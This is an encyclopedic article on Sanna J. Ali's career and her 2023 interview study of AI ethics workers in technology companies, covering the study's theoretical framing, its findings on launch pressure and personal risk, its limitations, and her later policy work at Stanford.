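# Sanna J. Ali: Career and Research on AI Ethics Workers in Technology Companies

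## Education, industry work and doctoral years, to 2021

Sanna J. Ali is a communication scholar who studies how technology companies handle the ethics of their artificial intelligence (AI) products. Her best-known work is an interview study of the people these companies employ to make those products fair and accountable. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found that these employees had little formal authority, had to win over colleagues one at a time, and took considerable personal risks when they raised problems. Ali did the research as a doctoral student at Stanford University and later worked there as an AI policy analyst.

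### Degrees, jobs and fellowships

Ali studied at Stanford for a Bachelor of Science in Science, Technology, and Society, a field concerned with how technology and society shape each other. She then earned a Master of Science in Information and Computer Science at the University of California, Irvine, and returned to Stanford for a PhD in Communication. Her staff biography, the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Sanna Ali*, lists all three degrees without dates. A student newspaper article, *15 of 18 candidates win election to Graduate Student Council* (Pak, 2020), described her as a third-year doctoral student in May 2020, so she probably started in autumn 2017. She finished in 2023, according to the library record of her dissertation, *Relational work, post-bureaucracy, and inequality in Silicon Valley*.

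Before her doctorate, Ali worked in user experience research at Meta, Amazon and Pinterest. User experience researchers study how people use a product, through observation, interviews or surveys, and advise designers and engineers on what to change. The decision to make a change usually rests with the product team, the engineers and managers who build and launch the product and control its schedule and budget. Ali's biography does not specify which products she worked on or how long she stayed at each company, and it does not connect these jobs to her later research.

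A communication department may seem an odd place from which to study technology companies. The discipline deals with how people exchange information, through which media, and with what effects, and for most of its history that meant the press, broadcasting and political persuasion. Much of the same traffic now passes through systems that a handful of companies own, and researchers have followed it there. The Stanford Department of Communication's *Doctoral Students* lists people who study the psychological effects of AI and social media, and one who asks how online platforms shape political communication. There is also an older habit in the field of studying newsrooms as workplaces, to see how journalists' routines and their employers' demands affect the news. The same questions apply to software engineers. Angèle Christin, a professor in the department and the second author of Ali's 2023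 study, has done fieldwork among web journalists, judges and prosecutors, and social media influencers. Her subject, according to Stanford HAI's *Angèle Christin*, is how AI technologies and professional cultures shape one another. (Stanford HAI is the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence.)

Ali held two fellowships during her PhD, but her biography does not give the year of either. As a Google Policy Fellow, she worked at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit organisation in Washington, DC that campaigns for civil liberties online. She was also a Dissertation Fellow at Stanford's Center for Comparative Studies in Race and Ethnicity. Her dissertation dealt in part with racial and gender inequality at work.

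She also spent two years in student government. Voters in the social sciences district elected her to the Graduate Student Council in May 2020, and a year later the councillors unanimously chose her and a law student, KC Shah, to lead it. The Stanford Daily's *GSC elects new co-chairs, plans to focus on increased representation* (2021) calls them co-chairs, while Ali's Stanford biography calls her "Chair". One of the council's causes that year was health insurance. At a meeting in November 2021, reported in *GSC outlines priorities for healthcare advocacy, criticizes lack of grad student representation* (2021), Ali pointed out that not every department paid the full cost of its PhD students' insurance, and she argued for graduate student committees as a direct way to learn what different students needed. Several councillors wanted full coverage from every department that funds PhD students.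 Another, Jamie Fine, objected that this would help only some PhD students, and preferred to ask for more choice within the university's plan. Two months later the president and provost of Stanford, Tessier-Lavigne and Drell (2022), announced in *Affordability enhancements at Stanford* that from September 2022 the university would pay the whole premium for graduate students on research or teaching assistantships, or on comparable fellowships. Students' partners and children still got no subsidy. Ali's biography says she "successfully secured healthcare subsidies for thousands of graduate student workers", but the president and provost credited an Affordability Task Force and named neither Ali nor the council. *Stanford unveils measures to tackle affordability issues* (2022), in the student newspaper, noted that the council had complained about insurance costs to the Faculty Senate some months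 before, and in the paper's *GSC praises Stanford's affordability enhancements* (2022) the councillor Jason Anderson claimed the achievement for the council as a whole. The timing makes it plausible that the council's pressure helped, but none of these accounts separates Ali's share from that of Shah and the others.

### The backlash of 2018

If Ali started her doctorate in 2017, her first year coincided with a sharp turn in public opinion against the technology industry, which journalists named the "techlash". Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, defines the word as growing public animosity toward the major technology companies, and notes that Oxford Dictionaries and the *Financial Times* both put it among their words of the year for 2018.

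The scandals behind it had been building for some time. Fraudulent stories spread widely on social media during the 2016 US presidential election, and many commentators, including Hillary Clinton, blamed Facebook for the result. That year the news organisation ProPublica also examined a program that criminal courts used to predict reoffending, and reported that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. In 2018 *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* reported that Cambridge Analytica, a voter-profiling firm, had taken information from millions of Facebook users without their knowledge to target advertisements for Donald Trump's campaign. The same year, journalists revealed that Google was working with the US Department of Defense on Project Maven, an effort to build software that analyses drone footage. Ali and colleagues recount that Congress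 called Silicon Valley executives to testify several times, on subjects from election misinformation to competition.

Cambridge Analytica exploited weak privacy rules, Project Maven raised the question of which customers a company should serve, and the court program made errors that fell more heavily on one group than another. Companies dealt with all of these different problems under the single heading of "ethics". In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) thought the word therefore covered too much, since a company could not easily tell whether a given problem belonged to its lawyers, personnel department, engineers or business strategists.

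### AI principles and ethics teams

Many companies responded by publishing AI principles, lists of values they promised to respect when building and selling AI. Google wrote its principles in direct response to the Maven affair. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stop the work, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the principles on 7 June 2018. Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments* reported that Google had also agreed not to renew the contract. The first objective in Google's *AI Principles* is "Be socially beneficial", and the document commits the company to naming some applications it will not pursue.

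Such documents multiplied quickly. Green cites one analysis of 36 prominent examples, in which the count rises from 2 in 2014 to 16 in 2018, and another from 2019 that found 84 sets of guidelines around the world, but none from Africa or South America. The documents were very similar, with transparency, fairness, responsibility, privacy and the avoidance of harm recurring throughout. Green is suspicious of so much agreement because two companies can both promise fairness and mean incompatible things by it, and the promise doesn't help an engineer choose between those meanings.

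Companies also hired people to work on responsible AI, the industry's usual name for work inside a company to make its AI systems fair, accountable, transparent and safe to use. Many people use the term interchangeably with "AI ethics". An AI ethics worker is anyone a company employs to bring these concerns into product development, whatever the job title. Their teams have names such as "Trust and Safety" and "Responsible AI", according to Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023). These workers may look for problems in training data, adjust a finished model so that it treats groups of people more evenly, or judge whether anyone can explain the model's decisions well enough for its intended use. Much of this work is unsettled even in theory, because researchers still disagree about what fairness means, how to measure it and how much of it is enough.

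Larger firms set up formal bodies for AI ethics work. Microsoft created an Office of Responsible AI and an internal committee called Aether. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), a collection of critical essays, cites them as an example of a company trying to go beyond stating principles. Google reported in its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) that more than 10,000 employees had taken training on unfair bias in machine learning, but this figure measures attendance and doesn't show whether any product changed. Universities were active in the same period, and the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), where Ali would publish her study, held its first annual meeting in February 2018.

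Nearly all of the ethics workers whom Metcalf and colleagues interviewed gave outside pressure as a primary reason that their jobs existed. Companies also had a financial motive. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had begun warning investors that ethical problems with AI products could hurt its revenue.

### The charge of ethics washing

If companies had taken up ethics because of outside pressure, critics could reasonably ask whether they only wanted the pressure to stop. Critics call this ethics washing, which means feigning or exaggerating ethical concern to protect a company's reputation. Ali and colleagues quote a definition based on sincerity, in which a company is guilty if it is "fabricating or exaggerating" its interest in AI that works for everyone. Green adds a political purpose, arguing that companies adopt the language of ethics to defuse criticism and resist government regulation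 while changing their conduct little.

Green's argument is largely about power. Companies' ethics boards and principles could not veto a project or require anyone to behave differently. Professional computing societies had codes of conduct but no meaningful way to punish members who broke them. He also objects that corporate ethics focuses on individual engineers, as though harm came mainly from careless design. Engineers have little say over a business model that depends on collecting personal data, and executives can keep staff from seeing the full scope of a controversial project. Staff who find out and protest often resign, or the company replaces them.

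He cites some testimony from people who had dealt closely with the companies. An outside researcher who had worked with Twitter on a stalled effort to reduce harassment got the impression that the company cared more about deflecting criticism than about the harassment. In 2020 the human rights organisation Access Now left the Partnership on AI, a coalition that Amazon, Facebook, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft had founded four years earlier to promote good practice, saying it had not seen the partnership change its member companies' attitudes. Both judgements come from disappointed participants who had not worked on ethics inside these firms.

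Project Maven fits the charge less well, because Google reportedly gave up a military contract, at real cost, and put limits on its future work in writing. But it did so after thousands of its employees had protested, and it kept working with the military in other ways. Green would probably see the episode as support for his view that the most notable improvements in technology have come from collective action by workers, activists, journalists and scholars. He still does not dismiss ethics as worthless, and sees the real dispute as being over what it should require of a company and who gets to decide.

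Outsiders had few ways to tell whether a company's ethics principles or training courses ever delayed a launch. The ethics workers themselves were best placed to know. Ali told Stanford HAI of the common worry that "these companies talk the talk but don't walk the walk." Scholars had by then written a great deal about AI principles and technical remedies for bias, but Ali and colleagues found much less about what happened when an employee brought either to a product team.

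## How the project and its team took shape, 2021 to 2022

Scholars often criticised companies' AI principles as vague and toothless, or for treating the spread of AI as inevitable. Ali and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone inside the companies applied these principles or the technical remedies for bias, and what got in the way.

Ali and colleagues cite a few researchers who had come close to this question. In 2019 Holstein and colleagues asked people in the industry what they needed to make their systems fairer, and identified a need for software to guide the collection of training data. In 2022 Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed people who audit algorithms, and 80% said they had at least once made recommendations that nobody carried out. Ali and colleagues thought such studies did not look closely enough at how companies work to explain why good advice went unused.

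### Metcalf, Moss and boyd on "ethics owners"

The closest earlier study was *Owning Ethics*, from 2019. Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people from well-known technology companies that had more than 1,000 employees and were based in California or had a sizeable office there. Two were outspoken employees who supervised nobody. The rest led teams or held other senior posts, and most of the 17 had a strong background in computer science. Their titles included "responsible AI lead" and "civil liberties lead", according to Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020). The researchers called them "ethics owners", because in corporate speech "owning" a project means being responsible for it across several departments.

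One of these people worked for a company that sells software to other businesses. She had turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guideline for screening out problematic customers, and she spent a fair amount of her paid time criticising her own industry. Metcalf and colleagues found it remarkable that a company would employ her to do this, but they doubted that people like her could change much, because three beliefs common in Silicon Valley hindered such work.

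Meritocracy, the belief that people rise through ability, encourages successful engineers to assume that they can judge ethical questions as well as technical ones, and to dismiss legislators who have a poor grasp of the technical details. Technological solutionism is the belief that every problem has a technical fix. It reduces ethics to a checklist or a piece of software, and a team that has completed it can think the matter closed. Moss objected at a Stanford seminar that many of the most stubborn harms come from products that "work exactly as intended". Market fundamentalism is the belief that the market should decide which ideas are good. It led ethics owners to feel pressure to propose only what would not hurt profits, and one executive worried that following rules its competitors ignored would put a company at a disadvantage.

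Ethics owners often worked within these beliefs, which made sense because engineers cooperate more readily with a checklist that resembles the tools they already use. Metcalf and colleagues feared that working this way would only return companies to business as usual. They compared the danger to what happened at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger was lost. In the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account, engineers and managers there followed their risk procedures responsibly and still came to accept one warning sign after another. Metcalf and colleagues also thought companies learned too little from each other, since firms rarely talk about the harmful products they decided not to launch.

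Ali and colleagues accepted this analysis but considered it abstract. A belief in the market does not by itself explain how a particular fairness test gets dropped from a product schedule. They set out to find the "concrete organizational roadblocks" through which such beliefs take effect. The contrast is a little overstated, because Metcalf and colleagues had already reported concrete obstacles. At nearly every meeting of ethics owners they attended, people discussed how hard it was to get any measure of ethics into the annual reviews on which employees' careers depend. Their interviewees also struggled to say where in the company hierarchy an ethics owner belonged. Ali's team made such obstacles their main subject.

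Metcalf and Moss presented their study at Stanford HAI on 1 May 2020, during Ali's doctorate. It is not known whether she attended.

### AI ethics in Ali's dissertation

AI ethics work is one of two cases in Ali's dissertation, *Relational work, post-bureaucracy, and inequality in Silicon Valley*. The other is WeWork, a company that rents out shared offices, where she studied the emotional labour of employees she calls "culture workers". Both cases involve relational work, the effort people put into the relationships their jobs depend on. Ali wanted to know how much of this effort Silicon Valley requires now that many of its companies have loosened their formal hierarchies, and how it burdens women and members of racial minorities in particular. AI ethics workers suited the question well because they had to win people over case by case.

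In the abstract, Ali argues that companies' pursuit of legitimacy makes their ethics programmes resemble one another, and that this limits what they do. The 2023 paper does not develop this argument. Metcalf and colleagues had made a similar point about companies that copy each other's responses to scandals.

In the abstract, Ali gives scholarly reasons for choosing her subject but no personal ones. Her earlier jobs in user experience research, which also depends on persuading product teams, are a plausible but undocumented influence on the choice. Ali and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Richmond Wong of how user experience professionals promote their values at work as a precedent for their approach, but they do not mention that Ali had been one of these professionals.

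Angèle Christin supervised the dissertation. The other committee members were James Hamilton, Melissa Valentine and Fred Turner. Ali cites Turner's work on utopian thinking about technology in Silicon Valley.

### The co-authors and the HAI grant

Christin is an ethnographer, a researcher who observes people at length in their own surroundings. In a 2017 article, *Algorithms in Practice*, she compared web journalism with criminal justice. Ali and colleagues cite it as a precedent for studying AI "in practice", meaning how people use a system as well as how it is designed. They also cite her 2020 article *The ethnographer and the algorithm* when explaining that they used LinkedIn's automated recommendations to find people to interview. Christin was an associate professor of communication in 2023 and still held that post in 2026, when she was also a senior fellow at Stanford HAI. She has since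 studied Meta with other colleagues, and they describe conflicts at the company between engagement, public debate and users' wellbeing, in which engagement usually takes priority.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, a December 2023 policy brief by Ali, Christin and colleagues, gives the other two authors' positions. Andrew Smart was a "sociotechnical researcher" in Google's Responsible AI Impact Lab, studying technology together with the people and institutions around it. He had co-written a 2020 framework for internal algorithmic audits, in which a company's own staff examine a system for likely harms. Riitta Katila, who studies innovation and organisations, was a professor of management science and engineering at Stanford and directed the Stanford Technology Ventures Program, the engineering school's centre for entrepreneurship.

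The paper states that Ali conducted all the interviews but does not otherwise specify how the work was divided. Katila's and Smart's backgrounds might suggest that she supplied the organisational theory and he the contacts in industry, but the paper does not confirm this. It lists Google as Smart's employer without further comment, although Google is one of the companies whose treatment of ethics staff the interviewees brought up.

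A Stanford HAI seed grant funded the project, according to the paper's acknowledgement. These grants support "new, ambitious, and speculative ideas", and Stanford HAI's *Seed Research Grants* expressly invites ethnographic proposals. The acknowledgement does not give the grant's year or name its holder. None of the four authors appears among the 2020 recipients in Stanford HAI's *Prior Seed Grant Recipients* or, it seems, in Stanford HAI's *Seed Grant Recipients 2022*. The most likely year is 2021, since the team was already observing industry events in 2022, but this is an inference.

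In October 2021, Stanford HAI announced $2 million in funding for 25 teams, an average of $80,000 each (Stanford HAI, 2021). Before receiving any money, every proposal had to pass an ethics review in which the researchers assessed possible harm to society. If Ali's project was among the 25, it went through the kind of early, mandatory check she later recommended for AI products.

Ali's documented ties to HAI are this grant and the policy brief. The paper lists her affiliation as Stanford University, and its publication record also names the Department of Communication.

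### Two kinds of decoupling

To explain why a company might announce a policy but change little, the team used neo-institutional theory, sociological work on how organisations acquire their rules and structures. Scholars in this tradition attribute change either to outside pressure, such as new regulation or social upheaval, or to people within the organisation.

An organisation under outside pressure needs to look legitimate, and a formal policy helps, but daily practice may not follow the policy. Sociologists call this policy-practice decoupling. Ali and colleagues give the example of a school principal who introduces a policy to improve teaching but is seldom in the classroom, so the teachers can carry on much as before.

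Suppose the teachers do follow the policy. Their pupils may still learn no more than before, and the school can hide this by giving less weight to measures of achievement. This is means-ends decoupling, in which people carry out a policy faithfully but it has little connection with its intended result. A technology company can have either problem. If it promises fairness but its product teams never test for it, there is a gap between policy and practice. The gap is between means and ends when every team runs a fairness test but nobody can say whether customers get fairer treatment as a result.

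Ali and colleagues draw on Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell's 2012 argument that means-ends decoupling has become more common. The public now expects organisations to be transparent, and a policy that nobody follows looks like a moral failure, so organisations have good reason to carry out their policies. Outcomes are easier to leave vague, especially when they are hard to measure. A company can then report its activity, such as the number of employees it has trained, and neither its managers nor its critics can show that the activity failed. Bromley and Powell also expected such decoupling where employees take up a cause from outside the organisation, and where the organisation has to satisfy conflicting expectations.

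AI ethics seemed a good candidate to the team because researchers disagree about what fairness is, ethics workers bring outside demands into the company, and those demands compete with releasing new products. If Bromley and Powell are right, a company in this position will tend to keep its ethics work separate from the rest of its work and go through one reform after another without settling anything.

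The argument is persuasive, but an interview study can test only part of it. Employees can report fairly directly that a product team ignored a policy. Showing that a policy was followed and still failed would require measuring what happened to the people who used the product, and the theory applies best where those effects are hard to measure.

### From institutional entrepreneur to ethics entrepreneur

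If outside pressure mostly produces policies with little effect, lasting change depends more on people inside the organisation. Ali and colleagues use the concept of an institutional entrepreneur, someone who tries to establish new rules or practices in an organisation, which they draw from a 1988 essay by the sociologist Paul DiMaggio. The entrepreneur has to imagine a different way of working, break with the existing one, build a coalition behind the new one and then make it routine. Success would "recouple" the policy with what people do and the results they get.

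Much of this is persuasion, and the team borrowed the term "theorization" for how it works. The entrepreneur first identifies a failing in the organisation and then justifies a remedy. For example, an ethics worker might show that a speech recognition program misunderstands certain accents, and argue for testing it on those accents before launch. An idea put this simply can spread to teams that have never met the person who proposed it.

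Persuasion matters even more in Silicon Valley because many companies there have fairly flat hierarchies. People reach decisions through discussion and personal influence, and formal titles count for less than in a traditional bureaucracy. Earlier researchers had similarly described employees who promoted privacy and security among software developers.

Ali and colleagues combined these ideas in the term "ethics entrepreneur", their name for an AI ethics worker who lacks formal authority and must persuade colleagues one by one. The term fits DiMaggio's concept imperfectly, because he wrote of "organized actors with sufficient resources" and the people in Ali's study were short of resources and often on their own. His definition implies that they would seldom have managed to establish anything new, which is less hopeful than the word "entrepreneur" suggests.

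Ali asked her interviewees open questions about their tools, their colleagues and the structure of their companies, and the team applied the theory later, when it went back over the answers. "Ethics entrepreneur" is therefore an interpretation of what these workers described, not a concept the team set out to test. It let the team move beyond the argument over ethics washing, because even when a company creates an ethics job for show, the person who takes it can refuse to be one of its "ceremonial props".

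## The interview study and its findings, 2022 to June 2023

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* came out in June 2023 in the proceedings of FAccT, which met in Chicago that month. It is based mainly on Ali's interviews with 25 people about their work.

### Finding people who would talk

The team began by spending about 40 hours in 2022 at public talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics, some online and some in person. Ali and colleagues then drew up a list of people to interview, adding names as they went to cover different jobs, backgrounds and kinds of company. The list reached 85 people. Interviewees suggested others, and in all the team wrote to more than 150 people by email or direct message.

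Only 25 people agreed to be interviewed, at most one in six of those asked. Some who declined had signed non-disclosure agreements, and some had been in touch with company lawyers who were concerned about intellectual property. Others worried about privacy or gave no reason.

Ali did all the interviews herself, by video call, and each lasted 30 to 70 minutes. She recorded 21 of them and took detailed notes in the other four, because those interviewees thought a recording might put their jobs at risk. Twenty-one of the interviewees worked, or had worked, on responsible AI. The other four were machine-learning staff with other duties, whom the team included to hear from the kind of colleague an ethics worker has to persuade. The paper does not say whether any of these four were also among the four who were not recorded.

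The interviewees included engineers, researchers and programme managers at consulting and technology firms with from about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees. All but one had a graduate degree. Sixty per cent were men, about half were white, and most were between their late twenties and mid-forties. The paper gives them pseudonyms and conceals their employers.

### Friendly colleagues, absent executives

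Most ethics workers found the product teams pleasant to deal with. Kate, a PhD student who had held AI ethics jobs at several companies, said people told her they were happy to help. But senior managers seldom required product teams to help, so help depended on goodwill and spare time.

Morgan, a former engineer who had worked on ethics at a large technology company, said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team when it stood in the way of a launch, because executives had nothing to gain by doing so. Sienna, a social scientist, found it hard to argue for any particular measure when neither the law nor the research was clear. Ayesha, a Black PhD student who had worked at several companies, gave executives some credit, because without them her team would not have existed. But the team still needed compulsory early reviews, people to label data, and the power to insist on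 changes before a launch.

Without that power, ethics workers had to act as the "ethics entrepreneurs" of the paper's subtitle. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, would find out whose opinion carried the most weight on a product team and make sure the right people were in the room when he presented his results. Ayesha depended on engineers' help but had to limit her messages to them. Some teams became defensive, and others acknowledged a criticism but said they would not act on it. A few tried to hand the whole problem to the ethics worker, who knew the model less well than they did.

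Ethics workers put more effort into the teams that cared about ethics and sometimes gave up on those that did not. As a result, the teams least interested in ethics were likely to get the least scrutiny.

One of the four outsiders, Siva, was a director at a large technology company. He said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that a small team could not keep auditing every product. He added that ethical problems rarely came up because his company was "well-managed". Ali and colleagues report that academics had criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

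The team also asked ten product managers they knew personally at large technology companies about responsible AI or AI ethics teams at their companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team. Six acquaintances are too few to support an estimate, and some may have known the relevant team under another name. Ali and colleagues treat the result as a hint that ethics workers are even more isolated than their interviews suggested, and leave the matter to future research.

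### Launch dates and late reviews

An ethics problem is often expensive to fix. John, who dealt with compliance staff, said a team might need money for a new dataset, money to relabel an old one, or people with time to run a fairness evaluation. If nobody had set these aside, the ethics worker had to ask the product manager to use the project's budget for work that might also delay the project.

Product managers had little freedom to agree, because company leaders set launch dates with investors' expectations in mind. Ali and colleagues connect this pressure with corporate slogans such as Meta's "move fast" and Amazon's "bias for action". Sam, who had left a large technology company for a non-profit, remembered that teams were not hostile and just told her they had to get to launch.

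Product teams also often consulted ethics staff late, after they had trained a model, when changing course was hardest. Gabriel, an ethics worker with a background in philosophy, thought most of the resulting anger would disappear if the two sides talked early, and he wondered why teams waited so long. Ali and colleagues suggest that ethics and product work follow separate logics, which keep them apart. A simpler explanation may be that nobody required teams to consult ethics staff earlier, and managers with deadlines had little reason to do so voluntarily.

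A small minority of interviewees described a better process, in which their companies required an impact assessment at the start of a project and a committee had to approve any product that the assessment marked as a "sensitive use". Stanford HAI gives bail and sentencing as examples of such uses.

Where no such rule existed, some ethics workers presented fairness as a matter of product quality. Kate rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers. She learned a company's jargon and told teams she was there to help them make a better product, which nobody could object to. Others concentrated on automated tools that took little effort to use. Kate's approach works well when the fair product is also the better one, but it is less useful when the right advice is to leave AI out of a feature, a situation several interviewees had encountered. A consultant in the sample thought the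 problem started with investors who would put $500 million into better advertisements that nobody needed.

### Metrics and the engineer's question

Technology companies often use a "North Star" metric, a single measure of success, such as revenue or monthly users, that every team is supposed to improve. Teams have their own smaller targets under this metric, and employees' promotions can depend on them. Someone advised Dave early in his career to get the chief executive to adopt an ethics measure as a North Star, saying it would change everything. Product teams commonly feared that a fairness fix would make their model less accurate. Dave often heard this concern but had not seen it happen, though the study has no measurements to confirm this.

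James, a PhD student, had interned at a company that made its money from keeping users engaged. His job was to look for evidence that the platform caused harm in the outside world, and the evidence had to be strong enough to show that the company would lose more money by carrying on than by slowing things down. He never saw evidence that strong. The company's data systems were not built to find it, and without it the company kept pursuing engagement.

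A company may not act even on a problem it can measure. One interviewee used to recommend fairness toolkits, programs that compare how well a model performs for different groups. When engineers asked him for the threshold ("Is it 80%? 85%?"), he often had no clear answer.

Suppose, for example, that a company has built a model that checks users' identity from a photograph. The model is 92% accurate for one group and 84% accurate for another. The launch is two weeks away, and an engineer asks how large a gap is acceptable.

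The toolkit reports a gap of eight percentage points, and the second group has twice as many errors, 16 in every 100 checks against 8. These figures are correct, but they aren't enough to judge whether the gap is too large. If the company tested only 50 people from the second group, the model's true accuracy for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 94%, and the gap might be due to chance. With 5,000 people, the range narrows to between 83% and 85%, and the gap is almost certainly real. The effect of an error on the person then matters too, since losing access to a bank account is much worse than having to take a second photograph.

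In *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, Fan and Wang (2026) argue that toolkits measure fairness gaps but don't establish when to act on them. They propose a rule that uses the size of the gap, the uncertainty, the number of people tested and the stakes to recommend fixing the model, monitoring it, collecting more data or doing nothing. In their simulations, this rule lowered the average cost of decisions by 19.2% compared with acting on the size of the gap alone. But someone still has to decide how much evidence a product requires, and Ali's interviewees seldom had that authority.

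The engineers' figure of 80% may have come from American employment regulation, although the paper does not say so. Under the "four-fifths rule", regulators look for groups whose selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object that popular fairness toolkits have turned this into a general test of discrimination. The rule was written for hiring decisions, and courts give more weight to statistical significance. The rule compares selection rates, while the invented model's figures are accuracy rates. Applying the rule to them would therefore be meaningless, although the model would pass because 84 is 91% of 92.

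The ethics worker in the example can therefore only say that it depends, and ask for time to test more people. The product manager sees a good model. If the second group makes up a tenth of users, overall accuracy is 91.2%, and closing the gap completely would raise it by less than one point. A delay would definitely set the team back, while the benefit would barely show in its metric. Since no rule requires a fix, the launch goes ahead unless somebody senior stops it. Ali told Stanford HAI that it would take only "a person with more authority than the ethics worker" to speak up, but that all the incentives favoured launching at once.

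### Reorganisations and personal risk

Many software companies use Agile development, in which teams divide work into small tasks, release new versions often and change direction quickly. Some companies reorganize just as readily. James had three bosses during a three-month internship and could not find out what earlier staff had tried. He compared the constant reorganization to A/B testing, in which a company shows different versions of a page to different users and keeps whichever does better.

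Of the three barriers in the paper's abstract, reorganisation has the weakest support. A reorganisation ought to hurt ethics workers especially, since it can remove an ally they spent months winning over. The abstract lists this as a finding, but in the discussion it is only something that "could" happen. Several interviewees mentioned frequent reorganisations, but James's story is about lost knowledge, and as an intern he had few long-standing relationships to lose.

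The last finding concerns the pressure and personal risk that ethics workers faced. Dave had started the AI ethics programme at a previous company. He left because he expected that, if a serious problem came up around a launch, he would be the one to see it and would have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. He thought companies did not recognise how much pressure this put on people too junior to be making such decisions. Sam said that calling loudly for more restraint was "a risky thing to do". Several interviewees were also nervous about being recorded, quoted or identified, which suggests that they meant what they said about the risk.

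Many interviewees believed that the danger was greater for people from marginalised groups. Ayesha said that those who treated the work as a vocation had often experienced discrimination themselves. She felt she had to speak up whenever something terrible seemed to be happening, even outside her own team. Some of the reactions she met in professional settings reminded her of white supremacist threads on Reddit, and she still had to answer them graciously. Many interviewees also mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines. Because of that publicity, the frequent mentions of her case are better evidence of what ethics workers feared than of what usually happened to them.

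People who feel more obliged to object plausibly also face worse consequences for it, but the study did not follow anyone's career or compare how companies treated different groups. Dave, a white man, had felt enough pressure to leave his job. The abstract of Ali's dissertation, *Relational work, post-bureaucracy, and inequality in Silicon Valley*, describes ethics workers as "often from marginalized backgrounds", but a sample chosen for variety cannot show how common such backgrounds are among them.

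### How far to trust the evidence

A sample of 25 is normal for this kind of research. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies, including Ali's, in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* and found that those using interviews averaged 27 participants.

A more serious problem is that the people who agreed to talk may not have been representative. Frustrated employees may have been keener to take part than contented ones, which would make companies look worse than they were. But lawyers or contracts may have silenced the people with the most to tell, which would make companies look better. Referrals add to the problem because people tend to recommend others who think as they do. Ali also told participants that she was interested in organisational barriers, so they could be expected to describe them. The study is good evidence that these obstacles exist and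 of how they work, but it is poor evidence of how common they are.

Because the firms are anonymous, readers cannot tell how many there were, whether several stories came from the same one, or how a company's own account would differ. Participants probably would not have agreed to interviews without anonymity. The study also did not examine any products, so it cannot show whether the ethics workers' advice would have made the products fairer.

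The paper does not say whether any interviewee worked for Google, as co-author Andrew Smart did, or whether Smart saw the transcripts before Ali removed the names. His job might have made the team less critical of the industry, or better informed about it. The published findings are unflattering to large technology companies, and Ali did all the interviews herself, which would have limited Smart's influence on what people said. About a fifth of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed had authors from industry, and five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research.

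Other research supports the central finding. More than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies often gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. But most of the 161 also relied on interviews, and only three involved watching people at work, so many may share the same bias towards people willing to talk. Their participants were also disproportionately Western, white and male.

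### Differences between the paper and its publicity

According to a Stanford HAI article published on 21 June 2023, Ali began the study expecting to find both decoupling and ethics entrepreneurs, and many of her predictions "panned out". In the paper, Ali and colleagues describe a less orderly process called abductive analysis, in which researchers move back and forth between their data and possible theories.

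The difference matters because results are stronger evidence for a theory when researchers used it to predict them in advance. Researchers who choose a theory after seeing the data will usually find one that fits. Ali may well have had the theory in mind from the start, but "hypothesized" is the reporter's word, and the paper is the more careful account.

In the policy brief they published that December, Ali and colleagues wrote that they had interviewed "25 AI ethics practitioners". Only 21 of the interviewees were ethics practitioners. The other four included Siva, who had never consulted a fairness team. The mistake comes from the paper's introduction, which mentions 25 interviews with ethics workers, although the methods section gives the correct breakdown. The HAI article also gives the correct figure.

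## Proposals, policy work and later research, since mid-2023

Ali had recently received her PhD when Stanford HAI interviewed her in June 2023. By that December she was a policy analyst at two Stanford research centres, the Cyber Policy Center and the Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab). Her new employers worked mainly on public policy, unlike the people in her study, who had tried to change companies from the inside.

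### Policy analyst at Stanford

RegLab helps government agencies use AI and advises on how to govern it. It lists a partnership with the city of San Diego, which used computer vision to improve road maintenance, and STARA, a tool that searches a body of law for particular kinds of provision. In July 2026, Stanford HAI's *Regulation, Policy, Governance* carried a report by the lab's staff on a scan of 500 million words of state law, which showed how far reporting requirements had grown. The lab also makes recommendations to the federal government. According to Stanford University's *Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab)*, an executive order on AI included some of the recommendations the lab made in Senate testimony in May 2023.

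The Cyber Policy Center publishes research on technology regulation and holds public events about it. The Stanford Daily's *Leaders in policy and tech call for balanced AI regulation* (2024) describes one of these events, a panel on a report about governing generative AI that the visiting law professor Florence G'Sell wrote for the centre.

Ali's undated biography at the Stanford Cyber Policy Center lists her as working on AI policy at both centres. It includes none of her projects there and only one publication, the FAccT paper. The last dated record of her post is the December 2023 policy brief, so it is unclear whether she still held the post in 2026.

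### Ali's advice to companies

In the June 2023 interview, Ali proposed only changes that companies could make without waiting for a law. She thought technology companies were unlikely to stop releasing new products so often, and looked for changes that could work with frequent releases.

Ali told Stanford HAI that companies should require an ethics review at the start of product development, so that ethics workers would no longer have to persuade each team that their work was worth the time. She also wanted them to have formal authority to insist on fixes before a release, because a worker who approaches a product team as an equal "can simply be ignored". The few companies that already required early assessments came close to giving them this authority, since their ethics teams could stay involved in a risky product from start to finish.

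Ali also proposed that company leaders reward product teams for involving ethics staff. Some of her interviewees suggested "ethics champion" bonuses for teams that made a product less biased or cancelled one with a serious problem. Ali agreed that companies should reward such decisions "in some way", but did not commit to bonuses.

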